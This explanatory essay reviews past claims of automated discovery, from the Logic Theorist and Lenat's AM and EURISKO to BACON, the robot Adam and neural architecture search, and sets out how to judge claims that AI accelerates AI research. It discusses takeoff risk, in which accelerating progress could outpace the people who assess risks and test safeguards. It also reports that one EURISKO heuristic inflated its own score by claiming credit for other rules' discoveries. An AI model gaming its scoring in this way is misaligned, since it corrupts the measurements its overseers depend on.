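# How past claims of automated discovery held up, and how to judge claims that AI is speeding up AI research

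## What a claim of faster research asserts

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It is much harder to establish whether this help has sped up AI research as a whole. In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

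An automated discovery system is a program meant to produce new knowledge (a law, a proof, a material, an algorithm, a design) with limited human direction. Since the 1950s, researchers and companies have announced that such systems had made a discovery or sped up a field. Some of those claims held up when other people tested them, but many turned out to be overstated. The systems have changed a great deal since then, but the ways people overstate their results have changed less, so the old cases are useful for judging new ones.

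### Why faster AI research would be a warning sign

Unlike a better battery, a better AI system can do some of the research that leads to its successor, which can then do more of it, and so on. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". A more gradual version appears in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in 2025. In that version, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and eventually all of them, after which capabilities could grow very rapidly if no lasting bottleneck emerged. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls this a runaway feedback loop. The result is usually called takeoff, a period in which AI systems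 improve AI so effectively that progress becomes much faster.

The condition about bottlenecks matters a lot, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and tend to find the easy ideas first. AISI accepts that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and Naam (2026) makes the sceptic's case at length in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Some observers see the present use of AI in research as the start of Good's loop. Others, as Toner and colleagues report, compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

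So acceleration would be a warning sign of takeoff but wouldn't prove it, because a company's progress could double in speed once and then hold steady. But takeoff by this route has to start with AI speeding up AI research, so anyone who wants early notice has to watch for that. Early notice matters because, as AISI points out, faster progress could outpace the people who measure what the systems can do, assess the risks and test the safeguards.

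### From one discovery to a faster field

"Our program found a new way to multiply matrices" is a discovery claim, meaning that a particular system found a particular result and that the result is true and new. "Our researchers now do two years' work in one" is an acceleration claim, meaning that AI has raised the rate at which a field, a team or a company makes progress. Anyone with the right training can inspect the multiplication method, but the acceleration claim compares the researchers' year with the year they would have had without AI, which nobody can inspect.

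People often offer discoveries as evidence of acceleration. To get from a discovery to an acceleration, they need every link in this chain:

1. The result is correct.
2. It is new.
3. The AI produced it.
4. A simpler method, or a person with equal resources, would not have produced it as cheaply.
5. It is useful.
6. The overall rate of progress rose as a result.

Someone who claims an automated discovery is saying that the result is correct and new, and that a machine produced it. Claiming that AI speeds up research means saying more than this, and evidence for the additional part is harder to find.

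A claim of faster research can fail even when every reported fact is true, as an invented example will show. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to test 300 ideas a year for making its training runs cheaper. About one idea in fifty works, so it finds about six improvements a year. The laboratory gives 50 of its 300 tests to an AI agent, which finds a trick that cuts training costs by 3 percent. Another team tries the trick and gets the same saving. Nobody had thought of it before, no human suggested it, and the agent cost less than the salary of a researcher doing the same search. The laboratory uses the trick in its next model and reports all of this accurately in a press release.

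Meanwhile, the human researchers used the remaining 250 tests and found five improvements instead of their usual six, so the combined total was still six. The agent saved the laboratory a little money but did not speed up its progress, because the laboratory was short of tests, not ideas. If the agent had picked all 300 ideas, and picked them twice as well as the people did, the year's total would have been twelve and progress would have sped up.

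An investigator can skip most of the chain by measuring a laboratory's overall rate of progress, without examining any single discovery. METR took roughly this approach at Anthropic. However, the rate of progress alone is not evidence of what caused it.

### Fair comparisons

Every gain is relative to a baseline, which is either an alternative method or the earlier rate of progress. For a program that searches through candidates, the simplest baseline is random search, which means trying randomly drawn candidates and keeping the best. If an elaborate search program can't beat random search, the extra work it requires brings no benefit.

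When a claim compares current progress with an earlier rate, the result depends heavily on which years and measurements set that rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and falls to 1.4 if it also includes other companies' models.

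A comparison between methods also has to give each the same chance. In a compute-matched comparison, every method gets the same amount of computing, including the computing spent on tuning, which people tend to forget. An inventor may spend weeks adjusting the settings of a new method, then run the old one once with settings that somebody else chose years ago for another purpose. The new method has then had hundreds of tries and the old one only one, but the comparison looks fair because the two final runs use the same amount of computing.

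Those tries raise the reported score even when the adjustments do nothing. Cherry-picking is reporting the best results without saying how many attempts they were chosen from, and it can produce an apparent gain by luck alone. Suppose the new method is no better than the old, and scores for both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 points. The best of 10 runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 73 points, and the best of 100 will be about 2.5 above it, at 75. Only about one run in 160 scores higher than 75, but 100 runs have a nearly even chance of including one. An author who runs the new method 100 times and the old method once, and reports the best score of each, will on average report a gain of five points.

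A rerun would expose this gain as an illusion, since the next score will probably fall back towards 70. But picking the best of many attempts can also produce a real result. If a program writes ten thousand candidate proofs and a reliable checker accepts one of them, the theorem is proved. The reader still doesn't know how much the proof cost, and ten thousand attempts may have cost more than hiring a mathematician. Publishing the number of attempts would solve both problems. So would publishing the best result to expect from the method at a stated budget, which researchers have a formula for calculating.

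Cherry-picking can also happen across publications, even when each one is accurate. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to share strong benchmark results freely, because they help with marketing and recruiting, but warn that weak ones could go unreported. A reader who sees only what companies choose to publish can't tell how many weaker results, if any, were left out.

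### Old answers and second attempts

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen because language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. Chan and colleagues point out that some tests of AI research ability draw on public code, public competitions and published papers, so a high score may overstate what the model could do with a fresh problem. Contamination also weakens claims of discovery, because the result may not be new. A model may produce a correct proof that its judges have never seen but that was published decades ago in a journal included in its training data. Close variants are harder to judge, because human researchers also legitimately build on closely related work, so a judge has to ask how much of the work the model still had to do.

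Replication is an independent attempt to obtain the same result, either by rerunning the original code or by rebuilding the method from its description. Rerunning the code will catch a lucky run or a misreported number, but it will also reproduce any bug in the code. Rebuilding the method is slower, but it tests whether the idea works without the original team's software. Both require access to details of the original work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so an outsider can weigh METR's reasoning but cannot redo the work.

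### What counts as progress, and who gets the credit

The last link of the chain needs a measure of progress, and progress in AI has no natural unit, though output is easy to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was adding eight times as much code per day to its shared software as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. It should therefore not be read as an eightfold uplift, where uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or a team's output per unit of time.

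Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If that amount halves in a year, efficiency has doubled, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. This is a better measure than lines of code, but its value still depends on whether the test resembles work people want done.

Even a large and real uplift for researchers gets diluted on its way to the overall rate. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes the point that progress also depends on computing power and data, and AI assistance does not directly supply either. One can put rough numbers on this with a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

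software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, as distinct from the training compute used to produce the final model. If labour doubles and experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. The exponent is an assumption, and a different one would give different multipliers, but if experiment compute matters at all, doubling the labour will less than double the speed of progress.

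Attribution is the division of a measured gain among AI, people, computing power and other causes. If the invented laboratory doubles its computing power, it can test 600 ideas a year. At one success in fifty, it finds twelve improvements, twice as many as before. If it also bought an AI agent that year, and the agent was no better than the people at choosing ideas, the agent deserves none of the credit for the increase, though people will probably credit it anyway.

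In real cases, the causes are harder to separate because they affect one another. METR put AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration at about 80 percent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more experiment compute, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to below half. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how to assign credit, since compute that a company bought because AI made its researchers more productive could reasonably be counted under either AI or compute.

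Anthropic has a policy that ties precautions to what its models can do, and the policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration includes both a baseline and an attribution. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be running, or the company must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. "Plausibly" is a low standard, which is probably appropriate for a warning.

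### Two ways to be wrong

Someone judging acceleration claims can err by believing a false one or dismissing a true one. A stricter standard of proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, so the right standard depends on how much harm each error would do.

Governments that believe a false claim can make hasty rules. Chan and colleagues mention that decision-makers under time pressure might adopt overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI development. A company that believes a false claim can hand over research to systems that do it badly. People who were misled will also be less likely to trust the next person who raises an alarm, even if that person has better evidence.

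When people dismiss a true claim of an ordinary discovery, the delay is usually bearable, because a correct proof stays correct while the sceptics come round. But an acceleration in research continues during the delay. If progress is running at double the old speed, waiting a year for better evidence means that what used to be two years' worth of progress happens in the meantime, or more if the acceleration compounds. Such a delay may already have occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

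The companies that hold the evidence have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. Chan and Huamani noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings came out, and a company in that position might well want to look fast to investors and unalarming to regulators. Toner and colleagues think that even new data on automation may not settle the disagreement among the experts at the Georgetown workshop, because those experts started from very different assumptions about how AI research works.

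## Rule-based discovery programs, 1956 to 2009

The first automated discovery systems followed rules that people had written by hand. The oldest, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created it in 1955 and 1956. Before it could run on a computer, Simon's wife, children and students acted out its steps. Newell and Simon predicted from these rehearsals that it would prove the sixty-odd theorems of one chapter. The computer version proved 38 of the first 52. It also found a shorter proof of Theorem 2.85 than the book's, and its makers wrote this up in a note with "L. T." as first author.

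For almost seventy years, people could check the figure of 38 only against old printouts and memoirs. Then Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran a published listing of the program on a modern computer, and it proved 16 of the 23 theorems he tried. That listing is a version Einar Stefferud reworked for teaching in 1963, not the code that produced the 38 proofs. A follow-up, Moews and Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), covers all 52 theorems. The 1963 code gave 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones, and both of the doubtful theorems are among Shrager's 16. One cause of the doubtful proofs is a faulty rule for chaining implications, which leads the program to print a proof of a theorem that its inventors had explained it could not prove. Moews also repaired the 1956 version, which had probably never run on a machine, and it proved 40 theorems.

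The figure of 38 looks about right. Nobody can confirm it exactly, because the 1957 machine code is missing and the program's makers don't seem to have published the time and memory limits they used. The reruns stopped before Theorem 2.85, but that matters less because a logician can check a single proof by hand.

### AM: from sets to Goldbach's conjecture

People had to tell the Logic Theorist what to prove. Douglas Lenat wanted a program that would find its own questions. In 1976, as a doctoral student at Stanford University, he presented AM, which started from elementary set theory and looked for new concepts and conjectures.

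AM stored each concept as a record with named slots for its definition, known examples, more general and more specific relatives, and estimated worth. The definition was a short program, written in the programming language Lisp, that checked whether a given object was an example of the concept. AM began with about a hundred of these records, most of them largely empty, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for filling in slots, inventing concepts and judging the results.

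AM kept an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, each with a priority and a list of reasons for doing it. It took the task at the top and ran the heuristics that applied, which filled slots, created new concepts or added tasks to the agenda. Then it took the next task. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, as well as the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. AM had no means of proving anything, so "rediscovered" here means that it proposed the statement after looking at examples.

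Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later rebuilt parts of AM to find out how it had worked. The route to its most famous result, as Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reconstructs it, went like this:

1. Lenat supplied a test for whether two lists are equal. AM loosened it and got a test that two lists pass whenever they have the same length.
2. A heuristic with the name CANONIZE took the strict test and the loose one, and looked for a way to convert lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this. The list (cat, dog, cat) becomes (T, T, T), and so does every other list of three things.
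3. AM then applied its existing list operations to these lists of Ts. Joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives (T, T, T, T, T), which a human reader recognises as 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplication came about in a similar way.
4. Another heuristic applied whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, and it made the overlap into a new concept. When AM broke numbers into their factors, some of the results were pairs. The number 7, for instance, has only 1 and 7. The numbers that give such pairs are the primes.
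5. A further heuristic took an operation and restricted it to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found the even numbers among the sums, and proposed that every even number is the sum of two primes.

The last statement, with an exception for the number 2, is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. AM had come a long way from sets and lists, and people at the time wondered how much further such a program might go. AM didn't go much further. Lenat himself judged most of its other concepts either already known or worthless. One of the worthless ones tested whether two things were equal and then put the answer, true or false, into a set.

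### How much of the discovery was Lenat's

In *AM*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) doubted that anyone could learn much from the program AM as Lenat had described it. They used it as an example of a wider problem, arguing that too many AI researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied, which left other people nothing stable to build on. Lenat had described a simple loop that picks a task and carries it out, but some of the rules turned out not to exist as separate pieces of the program. Some of the printed rules relied on undefined terms such as "similar". One rule raised the priority of any task that involved something the user had recently mentioned, so the user could have steered the program without meaning to.

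This criticism shows that readers couldn't tell which part of the system had produced AM's results, and that Lenat himself might have produced them. It doesn't show that the results were false. Lenat conceded that he had been sloppy in places and that AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big, rather than the 243 he had listed. He maintained that the loop worked as he had described it.

Lenat's fuller answer, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with John Seely Brown, appeared in the same issue of the journal as the criticism. Its abstract raises the question of "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such a program finds, and much of their answer lies in the language the program uses to write them down. AM was making small changes to short Lisp programs rather than really exploring mathematics. Because Lisp grew out of mathematical ideas about functions, a small change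 to the definition of one mathematical concept often gives the definition of another. For example, AM's definition of a "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set too. Replacing the word "set" with "list" throughout gives a valid definition of a list of lists.

An invented example shows why it matters that the definitions were short. Suppose a language has twenty symbols. A definition five symbols long has 95 neighbours that differ from it in one symbol, and a program can try them all. If a few of them mean something, the program will look inventive. A definition 300 symbols long has 5,700 such neighbours, and nearly all of them will be broken or pointless. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the share of useful results fell. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that, seen in this light, it looked "much more like a fluke that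 AM worked".

According to Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from the material that Lenat supplied, and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five edits away. A program that tried every edit in turn would eventually have reached both, so on these two results AM compares badly with a simpler method. Haase instead credited AM with creating intermediate concepts, such as numbers and primes, that marked a few of the many possible definitions as worth pursuing. An exhaustive search would have produced multiplication along with many useless definitions, and no way to tell them apart.

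But Lenat's contribution is hardest to separate from AM's in the step to numbers. CANONIZE produced a class of lists that AM labelled as bags of Ts, a bag being a list that ignores order. Lenat named this class "Numbers". Haase points out that AM never represented the idea behind the name, which is that all collections of three things have something in common. It had only a particular list of three Ts, and Lenat supplied the connection. Haase also offers a reply on Lenat's behalf, that this complaint is merely philosophical because the lists of Ts behaved like numbers whatever anyone called them.

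Haase's second finding, that AM used CANONIZE only once, is harder to answer. The rule could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, though it sounds general, and the lists of Ts it produced had no structure left for it to work on. Because this rule for forming abstractions worked only once, at the point where AM needed to get from sets to arithmetic, a reader may fairly suspect that Lenat had arithmetic in mind when he wrote it. Lenat himself wrote in 1983 that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because he had given the program bags to begin with, and bags are the natural way to represent what arithmetic operates on.

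Haase wrote his own program, CYRANO, to try to remove the weakness. Where AM picked one list of Ts to stand for all lists of that length, CYRANO created the whole class of such lists as a concept that later steps could work on. Joining two lists then automatically produced an operation on the classes, which is addition. Haase reported in 1986 that CYRANO had arrived at numbers and several operations on them from set theory. This replication with a rebuilt program supports Lenat's claim that such a route exists. It doesn't reach as far as AM's later results, and a year later Haase was still describing much of what CYRANO would do in the future tense.

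### EURISKO and the Traveller tournaments

Lenat's remedy for AM's decline was EURISKO, a program he conceived in 1976 that could also discover new heuristics. He first tried to let AM's rules modify one another, but the results were terrible because each rule consisted of long stretches of Lisp. He gradually broke the rules into many small labelled parts, reducing the average part from sixty lines of code to three, and small edits then began to produce sensible new rules.

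EURISKO became famous for winning at *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and the fleets then fight. The rules run to more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered a EURISKO fleet in the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. The fleet won every round. The organisers changed the rules, Lenat ran EURISKO again, and its new fleet won in 1982 as well.

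Lenat had started EURISKO with a fleet of about twenty large, fairly fast ships, similar to most other players' fleets. The program altered this design at random and simulated battles between the variants. It then compared the winner with the loser, formed rules that would have picked the winner, and used those rules to guide the next alterations. The simulated battle served as the scorer, the automatic test a search program uses to measure how good a candidate is. By the end the fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about five of the enemy's twenty. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

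Much of this success came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 would drop to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on them, so the first such hit left enough people to run the ship. Lenat openly said that the program had learned about the rulebook and not about naval warfare, which he thought was fine because he wanted to win the tournament.

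EURISKO's own scoring system also had a loophole. The program scored each of its heuristics for usefulness, and one new rule's score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat found that when other rules produced a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to move part of the code to where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

The division of credit between Lenat and EURISKO is less clear. Lenat typed in 146 concepts for the game, and the program then ran for 1,300 hours. About every twelve hours, he went through the results, deleted the heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded the ones he liked, for a total of roughly a hundred rounds of human selection. He credited himself with 60 percent of the win and EURISKO with 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. This estimate is unusually candid for a discovery claim, but it is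 a guess, because he reported no run without his selection.

Lenat didn't report running a simpler search on the same game either. He argued that one would fail because the number of possible designs is immense. A ship has about fifty parameters with around ten values each, which makes about 10^50 possible ships, before combining them into fleets. However, the size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard it is to find something good in it, since good designs may be common or may be reachable through a series of small improvements. Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so at most about 39,000 could run one after another in 1,300 hours. A compute-matched comparison would have given plain random mutation the same number of battles. Lenat did find that random mutation made almost no progress in another of EURISKO's tasks, a simulation of evolving animals. For Traveller, the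 closest thing to a baseline is the fleet that finished second in 1981, which was similar to EURISKO's but less extreme. At least one rival had therefore found much the same idea, though Lenat doesn't say how.

In other fields, EURISKO's results varied with how people set up the problem. After 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it had considered about a thousand new concepts and kept 200 as interesting, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. It did better at chip design, where it began by combining materials and electric fields and reinvented some well-known components. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer advising the project, decided that this level was too low and moved the program up to working with the paths current flows along. Soon afterwards, EURISKO produced a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. The design is real, and Gibbons's decision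 helped the program reach it.

### Forty years without the code

Nobody outside Lenat's circle could test much of this, because he kept EURISKO's code to himself. When people asked for it in later decades, he said he had no copy. AM was easier to get at first, and his thesis told readers which files to take if they wanted to steal it, but no public copy survived. In November 2023, a programmer known as White_Flame searched for those file names and found the files in an online archive of old Stanford computer files. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's directories had been behind a password until his death earlier that year. The directories held AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller.

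Another programmer, seveno4, later got EURISKO running with almost no code changes in Medley, a modern revival of the Interlisp system Lenat had written it for. The instructions seveno4 published in *EURISKO* are short enough to follow in an afternoon, but they include no reproduced results.

The run shows that EURISKO existed as a working program and that enough of it survives to execute. It doesn't show that EURISKO could do what Lenat said. To repeat the Traveller result, somebody would have to assemble the right version of the game files, run the program for the equivalent of 1,300 hours on a 1981 Xerox machine, and see whether it produced a winning fleet. Even then, they would lack Lenat's hundred or so rounds of selection, which are not in any file. It would be more informative to run EURISKO without human selection, then replace its heuristics with random changes and compare the fleets.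 Modern computers are so much faster that this should take little time.

### BACON and the choice of variables

At Carnegie Mellon University, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues built a series of programs, all named BACON, that looked for laws in tables of numbers. The best-known example is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. BACON's main rules were to compute the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, compute their product if one rose while the other fell, and report a quantity as a law if it stayed constant.

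Three imaginary planets with convenient numbers are enough to show how it works:

| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

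David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the hard part of the discovery was done before BACON started, because the program was given only the two relevant columns of figures. Kepler worked with a mass of observations, many of them irrelevant or misleading, at a time when hardly anyone expected equations to describe the heavens. He had built his early reputation on the idea that the spacing of the planets followed from fitting the five regular solids inside one another, and it took him years to find out that this was the wrong approach.

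The objection fits how the builders of such programs described them. Langley (1984) explained discovery as search through a problem space, with one or more starting states, operators for producing new states, a method of control and a test for success. In BACON's case, people chose all of these. With the starting state fixed at two columns, D and P, there are only 24 ways to combine them using whole-number powers up to the cube, counting a combination and its reciprocal as one. A program could try them all without heuristics.

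Simon reasonably replied that finding a law in given data is a real part of science, even if it isn't the whole. The same few rules also led BACON to Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric circuits, so he hadn't simply written Kepler's answer into the program. In 1990 he and Yulin Qin reported giving fourteen people the planetary figures without telling them what the figures were. Four found the law, using methods much like BACON's. Simon took this as evidence that the step requires ordinary problem solving rather than special genius. He and his colleagues wrote other programs for the other parts of discovery, including one that planned experiments.

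The experiment with the fourteen people can support the critics equally well. If ordinary people can find the law once they have the two columns, then something else must have taken Kepler so long. The two sides disagreed less about what BACON did than about what to call it. BACON holds up as a model of one stage of discovery, but not as evidence that a machine could have replaced Kepler. Its hidden help resembles Lenat's bags, since in both cases a person had already described the problem in terms that made the answer easier to find.

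### Two claims that outsiders could check

In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say only that order and grouping don't matter. The third, writing + for "or" and n for "not", is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, could settle the question. In October 1996, EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, took about eight days of computing to prove that the answer is yes.

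People had helped here too. Steve Winker had shown some years earlier that proving a simpler condition would be enough, and EQP proved that condition. McCune chose the search strategy. Researchers at Argonne had also been trying the problem with earlier programs since about 1980, so the eight days came at the end of a long series of attempts. This history affects who deserves the credit and how much work the proof took, but not whether the theorem is true, because other programs and mathematicians could check each step independently. Nobody had to interpret the output generously, as Lenat did with his lists of Ts, because Robbins had set the question sixty years before. Famous open problems are good tests for this reason, and AI systems have since solved a good many of them.

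Claims in biology are harder to check because someone has to go back to the laboratory. *The Automation of Science* (2009) describes Adam, a robot built by Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that enzymes had to be responsible for certain chemical reactions in yeast, but did not know which genes encoded those enzymes. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms to propose candidates. It tested a candidate by growing a strain of yeast that lacked the gene, with and without particular nutrients, and comparing its growth with that of normal yeast. Software chose the experiments, and the robot handled the yeast and the measurements.

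Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King and colleagues counted 12 of the hypotheses as confirmed at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a strong result, because if all 20 had been wrong, only about one should have passed by chance. But growth is indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the team purified some of the proteins and tested directly whether they carried out the reaction. These manual experiments supported Adam's conclusions.

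They also searched the older literature on the 20 genes and found that 6 of the hypotheses already had strong evidence behind them. Adam's database was incomplete, so the robot had treated settled questions as open. This reduces the number of new discoveries, but it also makes the method more credible, because Adam reached six answers that other people had established independently and that it had no access to. Those six are therefore a useful check on the other fourteen.

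King's group had also compared an earlier version of the robot with simple alternatives, which Lenat never did for Traveller. In a 2004 test on yeast genes whose functions were already known, they compared letting the software choose experiments with always choosing the cheapest experiment and with choosing at random. The software reached the same accuracy at about a third of the cost of always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. It did about as well as human volunteers. The result was good but narrow, because people had set up the problem and supplied the list of possible experiments.

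A second robot, Eve, screened compounds as possible drugs for tropical diseases. In 2015 the team reported that Eve had identified a new target in a malaria parasite for a compound already under study against cancer. The team estimated Eve's savings with an economic model, in which choosing compounds step by step cost less than testing a whole library. Later robot laboratories have run much larger searches, and checking each result by hand takes more work than it did for Adam's twenty hypotheses.

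## Machine-designed neural networks and optimisers, 2016 to 2025

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, published a program that designed neural networks, and many similar programs followed. This was the first large attempt to automate a part of AI research itself. Such a program needs only a computer, because it can train each design on examples and count the mistakes, whereas the robot Adam could not score a hypothesis until yeast had grown. Other researchers tested these programs unusually well, since much of the later work used small public datasets and university groups could afford to repeat the experiments.

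### A network that proposes networks

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on numbers from earlier layers. Training sets the adjustable numbers inside the layers, called weights. The network's architecture includes how many layers there are, what each one computes and which layers feed into which. Somebody has to choose the architecture before training, and in 2016 experts mostly did so by hand, through trial and error.

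Neural architecture search gives the job to a program. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, ran it as a loop:

1. People define a search space, the set of architectures the program may choose from. For images, each layer needed a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the picture.
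2. A controller, which is itself a small neural network, proposes an architecture one choice at a time. It gives each option a probability and draws one at random.
3. The computer builds the proposed network, trains it for 50 passes through the training images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 other images. The cube of that accuracy is the network's score.
4. An update changes the controller's weights. The choices behind a network that scored above the recent average become more probable, and the choices behind a network that scored below it become less so. The loop then goes back to step 2.

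In symbols, for a batch of m networks, the update moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) × (Rₖ − b)

where aₜ is the t-th choice in network k, Rₖ is that network's score and b is a running average of past scores. The expression needs only the scores, so the controller can learn without anyone explaining why one network beat another.

Zoph and Le tried 12,800 architectures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, training 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, puts the time at three to four weeks, or about 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days.

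Zoph and Le's best network misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images. The best human design of a similar kind had an error rate of 3.74 percent and ran slightly slower. But the network that the controller proposed had an error rate of 4.47 percent, which fell to 3.65 only after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided where two of its layers would go. A newer human design in their table had an error rate of 3.46 percent, with the help of a technique they hadn't used. Their claim that the program's network "rivals" the best human one was fair, but they had designed part of that network themselves.

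The result on text looked stronger. The program designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a network of that period applied to each word in turn, for the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The new cell scored 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Zoph and Le also ran random search on this task, and their controller beat it on both the single best cell and the average of the top cells.

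### Random search with a proper budget

Hardly anyone else had 800 GPUs, so researchers looked for a way to score candidates with less computation. They settled on weight sharing, which trains one big network that contains every candidate as a part. Each candidate takes its weights from the big network, so the program can score it immediately instead of training it from scratch. Two well-known methods of this kind are ENAS and DARTS. ENAS kept a controller like Zoph and Le's, while DARTS blends all the options, adjusts the blend during training and then keeps the strongest option at each point. Weight sharing cut the computation for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few, or even less than one.

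The papers that introduced these methods did compare them with random choice, but they tried few random architectures. The ENAS paper tried one, and the DARTS paper tried 8 for text and 24 for images. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and stopped training weak architectures early. It drew architectures at random from DARTS's own search space and trained each one briefly. The best quarter then got four times as much training, then the best quarter of those, and so on. This allowed random search to test over 300 architectures for text in 2 GPU-days and over 700 for images in 9 GPU-days.

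| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, percent |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as its inventors published it | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| ENAS, as DARTS's inventors reran it | 58.6 | 2.91 |
| DARTS, as its inventors published it | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| Random search, as DARTS's inventors ran it | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |

Li and Talwalkar concluded that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both tests, which is a little generous. On text, random search's 56.4 is slightly worse than the 56.3 originally published for ENAS, though Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce that figure. On images, they compared ENAS's 2.89 with 2.85, the best of their own ten training runs, which averaged 3.03. They had also given random search as much compute as DARTS, while a single ENAS search took only about half a GPU-day.

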